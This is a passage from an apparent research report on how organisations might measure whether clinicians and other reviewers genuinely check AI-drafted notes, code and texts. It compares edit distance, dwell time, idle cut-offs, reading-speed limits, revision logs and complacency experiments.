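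For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, researchers at the same health system asked 30 clinicians why they edit.

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Professional style and easier reading | 26 |
| Detail and completeness for the specialty | 25 |
| Billing, legal protection and matching claims to evidence | 25 |
| Accuracy of the record | 17 |

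Accuracy ranks last among the reasons for editing in the table, although adding a detail that the specialty needs can also correct an important omission. The table counts the people who gave each reason, not the edits they made, so accuracy could still account for many of the changes. But the other reasons can also produce a lot of text. A neurosurgeon makes sure the note says how many weeks of physical therapy the patient has tried, because insurers require this before they approve an operation. Another clinician writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out, as protection in case the patient turns out to have it.

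Several clinicians also described ways to avoid editing later. They say aloud which arm has the rash, name each finding as they examine the patient, or sum up the plan at the end of the visit so that the scribe can capture it. As they get better at this, their edit distance should fall even if they read every draft as closely as before. A hospital that interpreted the drop as less careful review would be penalising them for helping to produce better drafts.

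### The editor's own habits

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the edit distance can come from the editor. The researchers asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit three research abstracts each. Some received published abstracts written by people, and others received abstracts that the language model GPT-4o had written about the same papers. The researchers told only some editors the source. Editors could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their version. The table gives the average Levenshtein distance in characters.

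| Source of the abstract | Editors not told the source | Editors told the source |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 310 | 248 |
| GPT-4o | 245 | 211 |

The human-written abstracts came from papers accepted at leading conferences. Editors who weren't told where the abstracts came from changed 310 characters on average. Telling editors that a person had written the abstract reduced this by a fifth, though the text was the same. The drop for AI abstracts was smaller and not statistically significant. Reviewers accepted between 71% and 77% of the edited abstracts in each of the four groups, with no significant differences between them.

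Hazra and colleagues also found that, when editors didn't know the source, the abstract they received explained almost none of the variation in edit distance. They attribute most of it to the editors' individual styles. Editors with doctorates changed AI abstracts more than human ones, the reverse of the overall pattern. People polishing an abstract for a bonus have more reason to restyle it than a doctor at the end of a clinic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to clinical notes. But comparing two reviewers by their edit distance would still be risky without knowing how each edits a text that has nothing wrong with it.

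Translators also change good texts. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), editors received human reference translations as well as machine output. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the edited versions scored 0.90 for the human translations and 0.75 for the machine ones. Editors changed the machine output more, so the edit distance still contained some information about quality.

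The hospital study by Small and colleagues shows the risk of treating lighter editing as a sign of a better text. Ten resident physicians edited two summaries for each of 100 hospital stays, one by the patient's own physicians and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. They changed 31.5% of the AI summaries and 44.8% of the physicians' summaries, and Small and colleagues concluded that the AI summaries were closer to the hospital's quality standard.

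Senior physicians then compared the edited versions and found the AI summaries more complete. However, they judged that the physicians' summaries had fewer invented or wrong statements in 26% of comparisons, and that the AI summaries had fewer in 9.5%. Most of these differences were slight, and the three-minute limit may have led the residents to miss more than they usually would. Even so, the texts that were edited less had more errors left in them. The AI summaries may have needed less work to make them complete, and their errors may have been harder to spot. Judging accuracy by edit distance alone would have led to the wrong conclusion.

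### Technical, cognitive and temporal effort

Researchers who study post-editing, in which people correct machine translations, distinguish three kinds of effort. *Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues, 2025) defines technical effort as the number of edits, cognitive effort as the mental work of finding errors and deciding how to correct them, and temporal effort as the total time, which includes the other two. Edit distance estimates technical effort, but review depth has much more to do with cognitive effort, which may not show in the text.

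Vadehra and colleagues had eight professional editors correct thousands of English sentences, some in their original form and some after a grammar tool had already worked on them. Deciding whether a sentence needed correcting was one of the largest influences on editing time. An editor who decides that a sentence is fine has done this work, but the edit distance is zero.

*Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) measured all three kinds of effort by comparing post-editing with translation from scratch. Translators who started from machine output used 59% fewer keystrokes, took 63% less time and paused 63% less often, but their average pause was 12% longer. Long pauses are a common but indirect sign of hard thinking, so the translators may have spent longer weighing each decision even though they typed less. A count of edits would have measured only the drop in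 typing.

Edit distance tracks typing closely but editing time less well. Devatine and Abraham studied five professional translators and found correlations of 0.82 to 0.91 between Levenshtein distance and keystrokes. The correlations with editing time were only 0.55 to 0.73, so distance accounted for 30% to 53% of the variation in time. *Improving CAT Tools in the Translation Workflow* (2019) also found that more edits did not necessarily take longer and that time depended heavily on the translator. Many studies therefore report time and distance separately, as *DivEMT* (2022) does for professional translators working into several languages.

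Copying and pasting weakens the link further, because a pasted paragraph adds a large distance for a few seconds' work. Devatine and Abraham address this with a measure based on file compression. It counts how many pieces a program needs to build the final text when it can reuse passages it has already processed, so a long copied passage adds about as much as a short one. They tested it on 800 edits by four accounting experts, who corrected AI answers with a reference text at hand. Levenshtein distance had a correlation of 0.68 with editing time. The compression measure reached 0.71 when it could reuse only the draft, and 0.81 when it could also reuse the reference text. Levenshtein distance would probably have the same problem when clinicians paste from earlier notes. The compression measure still estimates only labour, not whether anyone found an error.

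In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) had thirty beginners edit weak and good AI drafts of audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what a video shows. Across all 112 editing sessions, Levenshtein distance and completion time had a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.68, where 1 would mean that both put the sessions in the same order. For the good drafts alone, ρ was 0.53. Part of the overall correlation exists because weak drafts needed more editing and took longer, about 31 minutes against 14. Do and colleagues think the correlation was lower for good drafts mainly because the amount of editing varied little. This is also a problem for anyone monitoring reviewers, because as drafts improve, most distances become small and differences between them carry less information.

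One of the good drafts, for an origami video, told viewers to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a turn of 90. Only one of 13 editors corrected it. The correction changes two characters, so that editor's edit distance could be almost the same as that of the 12 who missed the error. In contrast, a single weak draft accounted for 423 of the 664 deletions in the weak drafts. It had far too many descriptions for a video that already had continuous narration, and editors could delete many of them with little thought.

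### Weighting edits by meaning

Several research groups have tried to give more weight to edits that change what a text means. Small and colleagues used a language model trained on clinical notes to represent each summary's meaning as a list of numbers, then measured how much editing changed those numbers. This "semantic change" averaged 2.4% for the AI summaries and 4.9% for the physicians' summaries, even though residents had edited between a third and a half of the text. The method distinguishes texts well by topic, so it would place a note about pneumonia closer to one about influenza than to one about a knee replacement. But it would probably give almost identical numbers to two notes about the same patient, one with "no chest pain" and the other with "chest pain".

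Do and colleagues combine several similarity measures into one index. Half of its text score comes from matching characters, 40% from meaning and 10% from style, and the index also includes the timing and delivery of the narration. The index correlated with completion time slightly more strongly than Levenshtein distance did, with a ρ of 0.71 overall and 0.59 for good drafts. The researchers chose the weights themselves and acknowledge that the index can score repetitive deletions high and a careful repair low.

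A group at Dartmouth took a different approach for replies to patient messages. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compare an AI draft with a reply that a clinician wrote independently. A language model goes through the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and looks for matching content in the draft. Content that matches can stay, content found only in the clinician's reply counts as an addition, and content found only in the draft counts as a deletion. The score, called edit-F1, is

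edit-F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

Suppose the draft has ten sentences and the clinician's reply has five, four of which match sentences in the draft. The clinician would have to delete six sentences and add one. The other eight of the 15 sentences in the two texts match, so the score is 8/15, or 0.53. The score compares content, so rewording a sentence without changing its meaning doesn't affect it. A second version compares only broad themes, such as empathy, questions about symptoms or plans for what to do if things get worse.

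The best AI system scored 0.26 on content, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as saving a clinician about 26% of the edits. They also had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, which scored 0.24. By this measure, competent clinicians would rewrite about three quarters of each other's replies, so heavy editing of an AI draft does not necessarily mean that the draft was bad or the reviewer unusually thorough. The clinicians agreed much more on themes, with a score of 0.62.

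The framework predicts edits rather than observing them. A clinician may send an adequate draft even if they would have written something different, so real edits could be much lighter than the score suggests. The formula gives additions and deletions equal weight, although writing a sentence takes longer than deleting one. It also ignores how important each sentence is, so a missing instruction to call the clinic about dizziness counts as much as a missing word of encouragement.

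An organisation could also weight each correction by the harm it prevents, perhaps using the 0-to-5 severity scale from the Davis pilot, so that restoring a missing "no" would count for more than condensing a history. But someone would have to establish, for each edit, whether the draft had been wrong, which Guo and colleagues could not tell from the texts. Even if every edit were judged correctly, the total would leave out the errors that reviewers missed.

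Sorting edits by meaning could tighten the upper limit on the detection rate, (1 − *A*)/*e*, for reviewers who restyle most of what they sign. Suppose 20% of drafts contain a consequential error, and reviewers change 85% of drafts but change a clinical fact in only 12%. The limit is 425% if every changed draft counts and 60% if only drafts with a changed fact count, on the reasonable assumption that correcting a consequential error means changing, adding or removing a fact. The practical benefit is uncertain, because so many of the passages that Guo and colleagues coded involved clinical content that the limit for similar notes might still be above 100%.

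## Time on document

A note that a clinician signs unchanged has an edit distance of zero whether or not she read it. The time she had it open can sometimes rule out a full reading, since no one can read a full-page note in four seconds. A longer time is inconclusive, because a clinician who had the note open for four minutes may have read every line or may have been on the phone.

### Latency, dwell time and active time

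Suppose an AI scribe finishes a draft at 10:32. The clinician opens it at 11:04:00, views the medication list at 11:04:20, opens a blood result at 11:05:40 and signs the note at 11:06:00. An analyst can calculate three durations from these timestamps.

Review latency is the time from when the draft is submitted to when it is reviewed. Here it is 34 minutes, nearly all of it waiting. Dwell time is the time from when the draft appears on the reviewer's screen to when she acts on it, which here is two minutes. Active time is the part of those two minutes in which she was working, as estimated from the log. The estimate depends on how the analyst treats the gaps between recorded actions, which here last 20, 80 and 20 seconds.

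For code, latency is often the easiest time measure to obtain, because a pull request has submission and approval timestamps even if nobody records when the reviewer had the code open. But a latency of three days may include only three minutes of reading. If latency rises after a team adopts coding agents, reviewers may be reading more carefully or may just have a longer queue.

Dwell time is harder to calculate when a reviewer returns to a draft. *EHR-derived cognitive load is associated with guideline-concordant statin initiation in primary care* gives the example of a doctor who looks at a chart for three minutes at 1:00 pm, sees the patient at 1:40 and finishes the documentation that evening or the next day. The study adds up the separate stretches of work. If an analyst counted only the last stretch, a doctor who read the note at noon and signed it at seven could look like one who never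 read it.

### Idle cut-offs

To calculate active time, an analyst has to decide how long a gap in activity can last before it counts as idle. Rule and colleagues found no common standard. The record system vendor Epic uses a cut-off of five seconds. Its competitor Cerner allows gaps of up to 45 seconds, and also counts any minute with more than 15 keystrokes, three mouse clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement. Researchers who write their own rules have used cut-offs from 30 seconds to five minutes.

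They also differ in how they treat a gap that is too long. *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU* (Sinha, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) counted the first minute and treated the rest as idle. *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* left out gaps over five minutes entirely. The table applies several such rules to the two-minute review above, assuming the clinician didn't touch the mouse or keyboard between the recorded actions.

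| Rule for gaps | Active time |
|---|---|
| Stop counting after 5 seconds without input | 15 seconds |
| Leave out gaps longer than 1 minute | 40 seconds |
| Count only the first minute of a longer gap | 100 seconds |
| Leave out gaps longer than 5 minutes | 120 seconds |

The 80-second gap matters most, and she may well have been reading during it. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) puts the average for adults reading English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute, or about 20 words in five seconds. *National trends in oncology specialists’ EHR inbox work, 2019-2022* describes Epic's clock as stopping after five seconds without mouse movement, keystrokes or clicks, so it would keep running only if she moved the mouse, typed or clicked about every 20 words. A five-minute cut-off would instead count a short conversation with a nurse as work on the note.

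A single cut-off may not suit every task. In *Identifying Electronic Health Record Tasks and Activity Using Computer Vision*, Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues trained software to identify clinicians' tasks from screen recordings. The software classified time by task with 94% accuracy. It measured active time less accurately for writing notes, where little moves on the screen, than for reviewing test results. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a separate cut-off for each task.

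Some definitions of time on document exclude silent rereading, the part of the work most like review. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 27 junior doctors at a German eye clinic, some of whom used an AI tool that suggested how to continue a sentence in a discharge letter. Its measure of "active editing" time leaves out everything between the last keystroke and the moment the doctor leaves the text editor. That excludes phone calls, but also a silent read-through of the finished letter. The AI users' speed rose from 39.5 to 46.7 words a minute, while the others' rose from 41.8 to 44.4. The AI users could insert a whole sentence with one keystroke, so the gain doesn't show whether they read the suggestions carefully.

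### How well the logs match observation

Few researchers have validated these measures. Of the 102 articles that Rule and colleagues reviewed, only eight reported any validation, and several of those validations concerned the length of hospital shifts or which clinicians had treated which patients.

Sinha and colleagues compared the logs of a children's intensive care unit with recordings of clinicians' screens. The total time logged in matched closely, with a median of 61 minutes a day in the logs and 63 in the recordings, and a correlation of 0.98. Median active time, however, was 10 minutes a day in the logs, using the one-minute cut-off, and 47 in the recordings. The recordings probably overstate active time, because Sinha and colleagues counted clinicians as inactive only if they stayed inactive until the workstation locked, which took between five and 15 minutes. The true figure is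 probably between 10 and 47 minutes. Even so, the two measures of active time had a correlation of 0.72, so a log can show fairly well who works more in the record while badly underestimating how much.

In *Tethered to the EHR*, Arndt, Beasley and colleagues (2017) measured family doctors' time from logs that record requests from the doctor's computer to a server, but nothing that happens between requests. They therefore needed a cut-off for the gaps, and chose 90 seconds partly from the pauses a medical student saw while watching 14 doctors for 63 hours. The student's observations broadly confirmed how the logs divided the doctors' time between tasks, though the researchers had to reclassify some billing work that they had counted as ordering.

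Log times that are accurate over a day can still be wrong for a single note. Even the daily figures had errors in the intensive care study, where logged-in time was more than 15 minutes off on about one day in six. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared log times with an observer's timings at 101 clinic visits. The physicians' log-in and log-off times differed from the observer's by less than half a minute on average, but the standard deviations were 1.5 and 1.9 minutes. The error for a single visit could easily be as long as the two-minute review.

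A psychiatric hospital in Toronto tested its logs under more controlled conditions. In *Accuracy of Physician Electronic Health Record Usage Analytics using Clinical Test Cases*, a research assistant followed ten scripts of typical physician work in a test copy of the record system while a screen recorder ran. The vendor's logged times differed from the recorded times by 9% to 60%. Total time and ordering time were within 20%, but on one day the times for writing notes and reviewing charts were off by 57% to 60%. The researchers warn that percentage errors can be very large for tasks that take less than 30 seconds per patient, and many reviews of short notes will be that brief.

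Part of the error comes from deciding which task an action belongs to and whether a gap is idle. Measuring the time between two recorded clicks, such as opening a note and signing it, requires neither decision. Dwell time for one draft is therefore probably more accurate than these comparisons suggest, at least as a measure of how long the draft was open.

### Windows, screens and typing

An accurate dwell time can still be a poor estimate of reading time. If a clinician has the draft open in one window and reads an X-ray report in another, the clock for the draft may keep running. She may be doing excellent work checking the draft against the report, but she isn't reading the draft during that time. If two drafts are open at once, an analyst who counts the full time for each counts the same minutes twice.

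Recorded dwell time understates a review when the reviewer reads outside the monitored window. A programmer may download a code change and read it in her own editor, then open the review page only to approve it. A doctor may read a note on a phone or on paper. In both cases the recorded time may be a few seconds even though the review was thorough, so an organisation should find out where its reviewers read before drawing conclusions from short times.

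Writing also uses up dwell time. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman et al., 2026) covers 248 patients whose doctors used a scribe at a Melbourne hospital. The median draft had 168 words, and the doctors added a median of 50, which would take 58 seconds to type at 52 words a minute, the study's figure for an average typist. A doctor who had the draft open for 90 seconds would then have 32 seconds left for reading, enough for about three quarters of a 168-word draft. A fast typist at 65 words a minute would have 44 seconds left, just enough to read all of it. Without knowing how fast a doctor types, an analyst can't tell whether she had time to read the whole draft.

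### The reading-time limit

A person can't read more words than their reading speed allows in the time they have. Dividing that number of words by the length of the text gives an upper limit on coverage:

share of the text read ≤ time × reading speed ÷ length

The final notes in the Melbourne study had a median length of 203 words. At 238 words a minute, a note of that length takes 51 seconds to read in full. A doctor who has it open for 15 seconds can read about 60 words, or 29% of it. If she reviews the shorter, 168-word draft and changes nothing, she can read at most 35% of it in the same time.

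Dwell time sets only an upper limit on the share of a draft that a clinician could have read. Some of that time may go to phone calls, typing or daydreaming, so two minutes of dwell time are compatible with any coverage from zero to 100%. She can exceed the limit only by reading faster or by reading the text elsewhere. The formula therefore needs dwell time, added up over every opening of the draft. The clinician in the earlier example had two minutes, enough to read a 203-word note twice, but Epic's rule could count only 15 seconds of that as active time. Applying the formula to those 15 seconds would imply that she missed most of the note, when she may have read all of it.

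The result also depends on the assumed reading speed. Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute comes from 190 studies with 18,573 participants, and most adults read between 175 and 300. Since many people read faster than average, 238 is too low for a limit meant to hold for everyone. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* puts good readers with a college education at about 200 to 400 words a minute.

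Checking may be slower than ordinary reading. Brysbaert left proofreading studies out of the average, but describes old tests in which students had to find an awkward word in each paragraph. They read easy paragraphs at about 309 words a minute. In the harder Minnesota test, students averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. The psychologist Ronald Carver proposed separate speeds for skimming a text for its ideas and scanning it for particular words.

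| Way of reading | Words a minute | Time for 203 words | Most that 15 seconds can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding awkward words, Minnesota test (1978) | 130 | 94 seconds | 16% |
| Slower adult reader | 175 | 70 seconds | 22% |
| Average adult reader | 238 | 51 seconds | 29% |
| Faster adult reader | 300 | 41 seconds | 37% |
| Skimming (Carver) | 450 | 27 seconds | 55% |
| Scanning (Carver) | 650 | 19 seconds | 80% |

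Brysbaert found no evidence for separate reading "gears" apart from the difference between reading and scanning, and considers Carver's figure of 300 words a minute for normal reading too high, so the last two rows are rough but still useful as a test. A doctor would have to read at 812 words a minute to finish all 203 words in 15 seconds, which is faster than Carver's scanning speed and twice the upper figure for good readers. An organisation that calculates the required speed doesn't have to guess how fast a particular doctor reads. It can safely rule out a full reading at 15 seconds but not at 40, when someone reading 305 words a minute would have finished.

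### The emergency department estimate

Akhlaghi and colleagues used Brysbaert's average to estimate how much time the scribe saved. They calculated that an average typist would take 17.4 hours to type all the final notes from scratch. With the scribe, they allowed 0.7 hours for generating the drafts, 3.1 hours for reading them and 6.5 hours for editing, for a total of 10.3 hours, a saving of 7.1 hours.

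The 3.1 hours of reading is the number of words in the drafts divided by 238 words a minute. The study acknowledges that nobody timed the doctors. If a doctor signed every draft unread, the calculation would still count the time needed to read them, and so would underestimate the time she saved. At 130 words a minute, the pace of the 1978 students, reading would take 5.7 hours and the saving would fall to about 4.5 hours. Published time savings of this kind therefore depend on an assumption about how carefully people review, and are not evidence that the review happened.

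The estimate also excludes time spent looking for omissions. The doctors made 872 additions to the drafts, and 83% of these concerned information already in the transcript, according to a language model comparison. Some may only have added detail to a point the draft had covered briefly, but others probably restored something the scribe had left out.

### Skimming, templates and expertise

A short review can still be useful if the reviewer reads the parts where serious errors are concentrated. In the earlier invented example, a quarter of the words contained 60% of the serious errors. For a 203-word note, that quarter takes about 13 seconds to read, so a 15-second review is too short to cover the whole note but could be a fairly good spot-check.

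Familiar wording shortens the reading further. Every AI-generated note in the Melbourne study began and ended with a fixed line identifying it as such, which no doctor needed to read each time. If 80 of a note's 203 words are standard phrases that the doctor recognises at a glance, the other 123 take 31 seconds. Skimming standard phrases is reasonable in a template, where the wording is identical every time. But a language model may leave out a "no" in a familiar-looking sentence about a normal examination, and a doctor who only glances at the sentence will miss the omission.

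Expertise probably speeds up review too. A doctor who saw the patient ten minutes ago knows what the note should contain and where it is likely to be wrong. Brysbaert's participants were mostly university students reading texts by other people, so their average reading speed may not apply to a specialist reading about her own patient. But if she reads faster because she can predict the next phrase, she may also see the phrase she expects instead of the one on the screen. Her higher speed means she could read more of the note in the same time, not that she checks it as carefully.

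### Seconds spent on clinical alerts

The largest set of dwell-time data on automated messages comes from pop-up alerts in health records. In *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) analysed 1.2 million alerts that 3,796 clinicians received at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. They measured how long each alert stayed open before the clinician closed it. Clinicians closed 67% of hospital alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds.

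One common alert is a 36-word warning that nobody has entered the patient's dosing weight. Reading it takes nine seconds at 238 words a minute, but hospital clinicians closed alerts about missing data after a median of 2.1 seconds, long enough to read about eight words. Most of them can't have read such a message in full that time, but they may have known what it was about from the first few words. Elias and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may recognise an alert and choose a response that quickly, but suspect that many of the fastest closures are habit.

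Time on document can fall as reviewers become familiar with a task. In one study, clinicians spent a median of 10 seconds on a new alert about high blood pressure in each of its first two months and 6 seconds from the third month on. They had to select or type a reason for the high reading or a planned response, so part of the drop may come from learning where to click. They may also have stopped thinking about the question, but the study did not measure whether the alert continued to change their decisions.

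Alerts about patient safety stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 for the other types. The difference could reflect greater care, but safety alerts were also rarer and more likely to require typing or a change to an order. In hospital, alerts that needed a typed or menu response took a median of 7.1 seconds, compared with 2.2 for those that a clinician could simply accept.

Averages also hide large differences between individual alerts. In the small study *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology*, clinicians spent a median of seven seconds per alert on 26 alerts about genes and drugs, but times ranged from two to 68 seconds. Dwell time on the message alone also leaves out any checking that happens afterward. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts that primary care doctors could open when they chose, and after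 34% of them the doctor went straight to the patient's record.

### Inspection speed and missed errors

Software engineers linked review speed to missed errors long before AI wrote code. Formal code inspections, which Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in the 1970s, had recommended speeds in lines of code per hour. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) examined data from programmers who reviewed their own work during a training course. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after the analysis adjusted for the programmers' ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, code reviews found more than half of the defects.

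By the guideline of 200 lines an hour, a reviewer who approves a 100-line pull request after five minutes is going six times too fast. But the guideline is based on how many defects reviewers find, and exceeding it doesn't prove that anyone skipped a line. In the same study, reviewers who kept to the recommended speed still missed many of the defects.

### Looking without noticing

Eye tracking can show where a person looked, which dwell time can't, but people often don't notice what is in front of them. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty didn't report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

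The gorilla had nothing to do with the radiologists' task, so their failure to notice it doesn't show how often a doctor would overlook a wrong dose. *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007) is closer to the supervision of automation. The researchers tracked the eyes of 20 experienced airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots often failed to notice when the autopilot changed mode. In other cases, they didn't process the mode display deeply enough to understand what it meant for the aircraft. The displays were correct, but a reviewer of AI drafts has to recognise when the text itself is wrong, which may be harder.

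## Revision logs and other traces of checking

A revision log timestamps each edit, comment, approval and opened source. Dwell time is a single figure for the whole review, but with the log an analyst can see what the reviewer did first, where she paused and whether she looked anything up.

### Two routes to the same note

Suppose Dr Ames and Dr Boyd each receive a draft with the paracetamol error from the earlier example, which halves the prescribed dose. Their final texts are identical, with the correct dose and a shorter opening sentence.

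| Minutes since opening | Dr Ames | Dr Boyd |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Opens the draft | Opens the draft |
| 0:08 | | Shortens the opening sentence |
| 0:15 | | Signs the note |
| 0:50 | Opens the prescription | |
| 1:05 | Changes the dose to "1 g", then undoes the change | |
| 1:20 | Changes the dose to "up to two 500 mg tablets" | |
| 1:45 | Shortens the opening sentence | |
| 2:00 | Signs the note | |
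| 40:00 | | Opens a message from the pharmacy |
| 40:20 | | Reopens the note and makes the same change to the dose |
| 40:30 | | Signs again |

The edit distance is the same for both, but the order of events shows that Boyd had already signed the wrong dose when the pharmacy wrote to her. An analyst who compared only the draft and the final version would credit her with catching the error and overestimate the detection rate, *d*.

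Ames also paused longer than Boyd before her first action. At 238 words a minute, she had time to read about 200 words, and Boyd had time for about 30. Ames may have spent those 50 seconds on the phone, but she then opened the prescription and changed the dose to match it, which is hard to explain unless she had noticed a problem. If the draft had been right, an equally careful review would have left weaker evidence, because her log would contain only a pause, an opened prescription and a signature.

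Boyd's first edit was at the top of the note. That means little for one note, but if nearly all of a clinician's edits over several months are in the first few lines, and she signs seconds after making them, she may not be reading further. Or the opening history may need more restyling than the rest. Comparing her with colleagues who edit the same kind of note would help show which explanation is more likely.

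### Bursts of editing

Keystroke logs are the most detailed revision logs, but single keystrokes are hard to interpret. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) groups them into bursts. The researchers used the logs from the abstract-editing experiment by Hazra and colleagues and dropped 22 sessions in which they judged that the editor had used AI, leaving 869 logs with 236,033 edits. A new burst starts when the editor moves to another part of the text or pauses for more than two seconds, though the researchers merged false breaks such as a pause in the middle of a word. This gave 3,941 bursts, or about 4.5 per session.

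The researchers described each burst by its pauses, cursor movements, and mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions, and by whether it affected a word, a phrase, or a sentence or more. A clustering algorithm sorted the bursts into 16 types, which they grouped into four families.

| Family | What the editor mainly does | Share of bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Replaces words or phrases | 30% |
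| Expansion | Adds material | 28% |
| Pruning | Removes material | 23% |
| Restructuring | Reworks a longer passage with several kinds of edit | 19% |

The median burst lasted 16 seconds, and the median pause before a burst was 34 seconds, which left time to read about 135 words between edits.

The bursts also show a change that edit distance does not capture. Hazra and colleagues had found no significant change in how much people edited AI abstracts when they knew the source. But Da Silva and colleagues found that when editors with at least a master's degree knew that an AI had written the abstract, their share of restructuring bursts was 16 percentage points lower and their share of substitutions 19 points higher. For human-written abstracts, disclosure had roughly the opposite effect. The researchers attribute this to a stigma against AI text, but editors who left the structure of an AI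 abstract alone may also have thought it was fine.

The log analysis is less informative about whether editing made the text better. Passages that scored lowest on measures such as economy and coherence improved most, and edits to the best passages tended to make them worse. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that editors target the weakest sections. Some of this pattern would appear even if editors chose passages at random, because an extreme score tends to move towards the average after any change. The scores also measure style, so they would not reflect the work of an editor who checked every claim against the paper and found no mistakes.

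### What happens to accepted text

Some writing tools can track AI-generated words after the user has accepted them. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personalization Paradox*, had 46 people read two opposing articles and write an essay with the help of AI suggestions. They calculated two ratios from the logs:

revision intensity = AI words the writer revised ÷ AI words the writer accepted

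AI reliance = AI words left unchanged ÷ words in the submitted essay

Suppose a writer accepts 300 AI words, revises 60 of them and submits a 400-word essay that contains the other 240. Her revision intensity is 20% and her AI reliance is 60%. If she then adds 200 words of her own without looking at the AI's words again, her reliance falls to 40% but her revision intensity stays at 20%. Revision intensity is therefore closer to a measure of review, but like edit distance, it misses sentences that a writer checks and leaves unchanged.

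In one group, the AI based its suggestions only on passages that participants had highlighted, while in the other it used the full articles. The first group highlighted 45% of the reading material and read for about nine and a half minutes, while the second highlighted 5% and read for about six and a half. Yet the first group made about a third as many edits as the second, and its AI reliance was higher, at 0.92 compared with 0.71. Revision intensity did not differ significantly between the groups.

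Qin and colleagues think the first group highlighted passages to supply the AI with material, not to understand the text better. Alternatively, people who had chosen the evidence themselves may have found less to change. Either way, more reading time and more highlighting did not go with more editing, so an organisation shouldn't treat every sign of activity as checking.

### Opening the evidence

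A reviewer who consults a source leaves a more direct trace of checking than one who only edits.

| Check | What software can record | Why the trace can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the patient's record | Which page the clinician viewed, and when | She may have needed the page for something else |
| Following a citation | A click, or the mouse resting on the link | The reader may not compare the source with the claim |
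| Running tests on code | The command and the result | The tests may not cover the fault |
| Replaying the consultation | Which part of the audio played | The relevant fact may never have been spoken |

People seem to rarely follow the citations in AI systems' answers. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Participants clicked on or hovered over fewer than a quarter of the references on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The sample was small, and mouse position is only a rough guide to attention.

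A low click rate also doesn't prove that nobody checked. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants used outside web pages more than the links the AI provided. They also differed sharply, with 82 consulting outside pages for all six questions and 63 for none. If an organisation logged only clicks on the AI's links, someone who looked up every answer elsewhere would appear to have checked nothing.

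Consulting a citation may make a reviewer more likely to accept an error. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians were more likely to defer to an AI recommendation if they judged that its citation supported it. This was also true of wrong recommendations, which no source could have supported, but these were uncommon in the study, so the estimate for them is imprecise.

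A passed test is weaker evidence of checking when an AI wrote both the code and the test. One reviewer quoted in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) runs AI changes locally and inspects the tests, because AI-written tests can miss important cases "while making coverage look perfect". This local run is better evidence of checking than the automatic test result, but it may not appear in the pull request's history.

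If a clinician replayed the few seconds of audio in which the doctor prescribed paracetamol, that would be strong evidence that the clinician had checked the line about the prescription. Replay is possible only while the product still has the audio. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* calls for timestamps on each turn of speech, which would also make the right passage easier to find.

Records of checking are most useful when a reviewer changes little. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They saved no time because they still verified everything. A record of the sources they opened could distinguish them from physicians who changed just as much but checked nothing else.

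### The complacency experiments

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology measured verification this way well before generative AI. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and proposed a diagnosis. Participants could verify it by checking tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but each reading appeared only when they clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds. The log therefore listed all the evidence a person had opened before accepting the diagnosis. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings were relevant to each fault. They scored verification as the share of these readings that a participant opened, and used a low score as their measure of complacency.

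Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 23 engineering students, all of whom were warned that their diagnostic aid could fail. On the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, students opened 60% of the relevant readings on average. The aid gave a false diagnosis for the last fault, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings on the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. How thoroughly students checked correct advice therefore predicted fairly well who would catch bad advice. But about a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had opened every relevant reading first.

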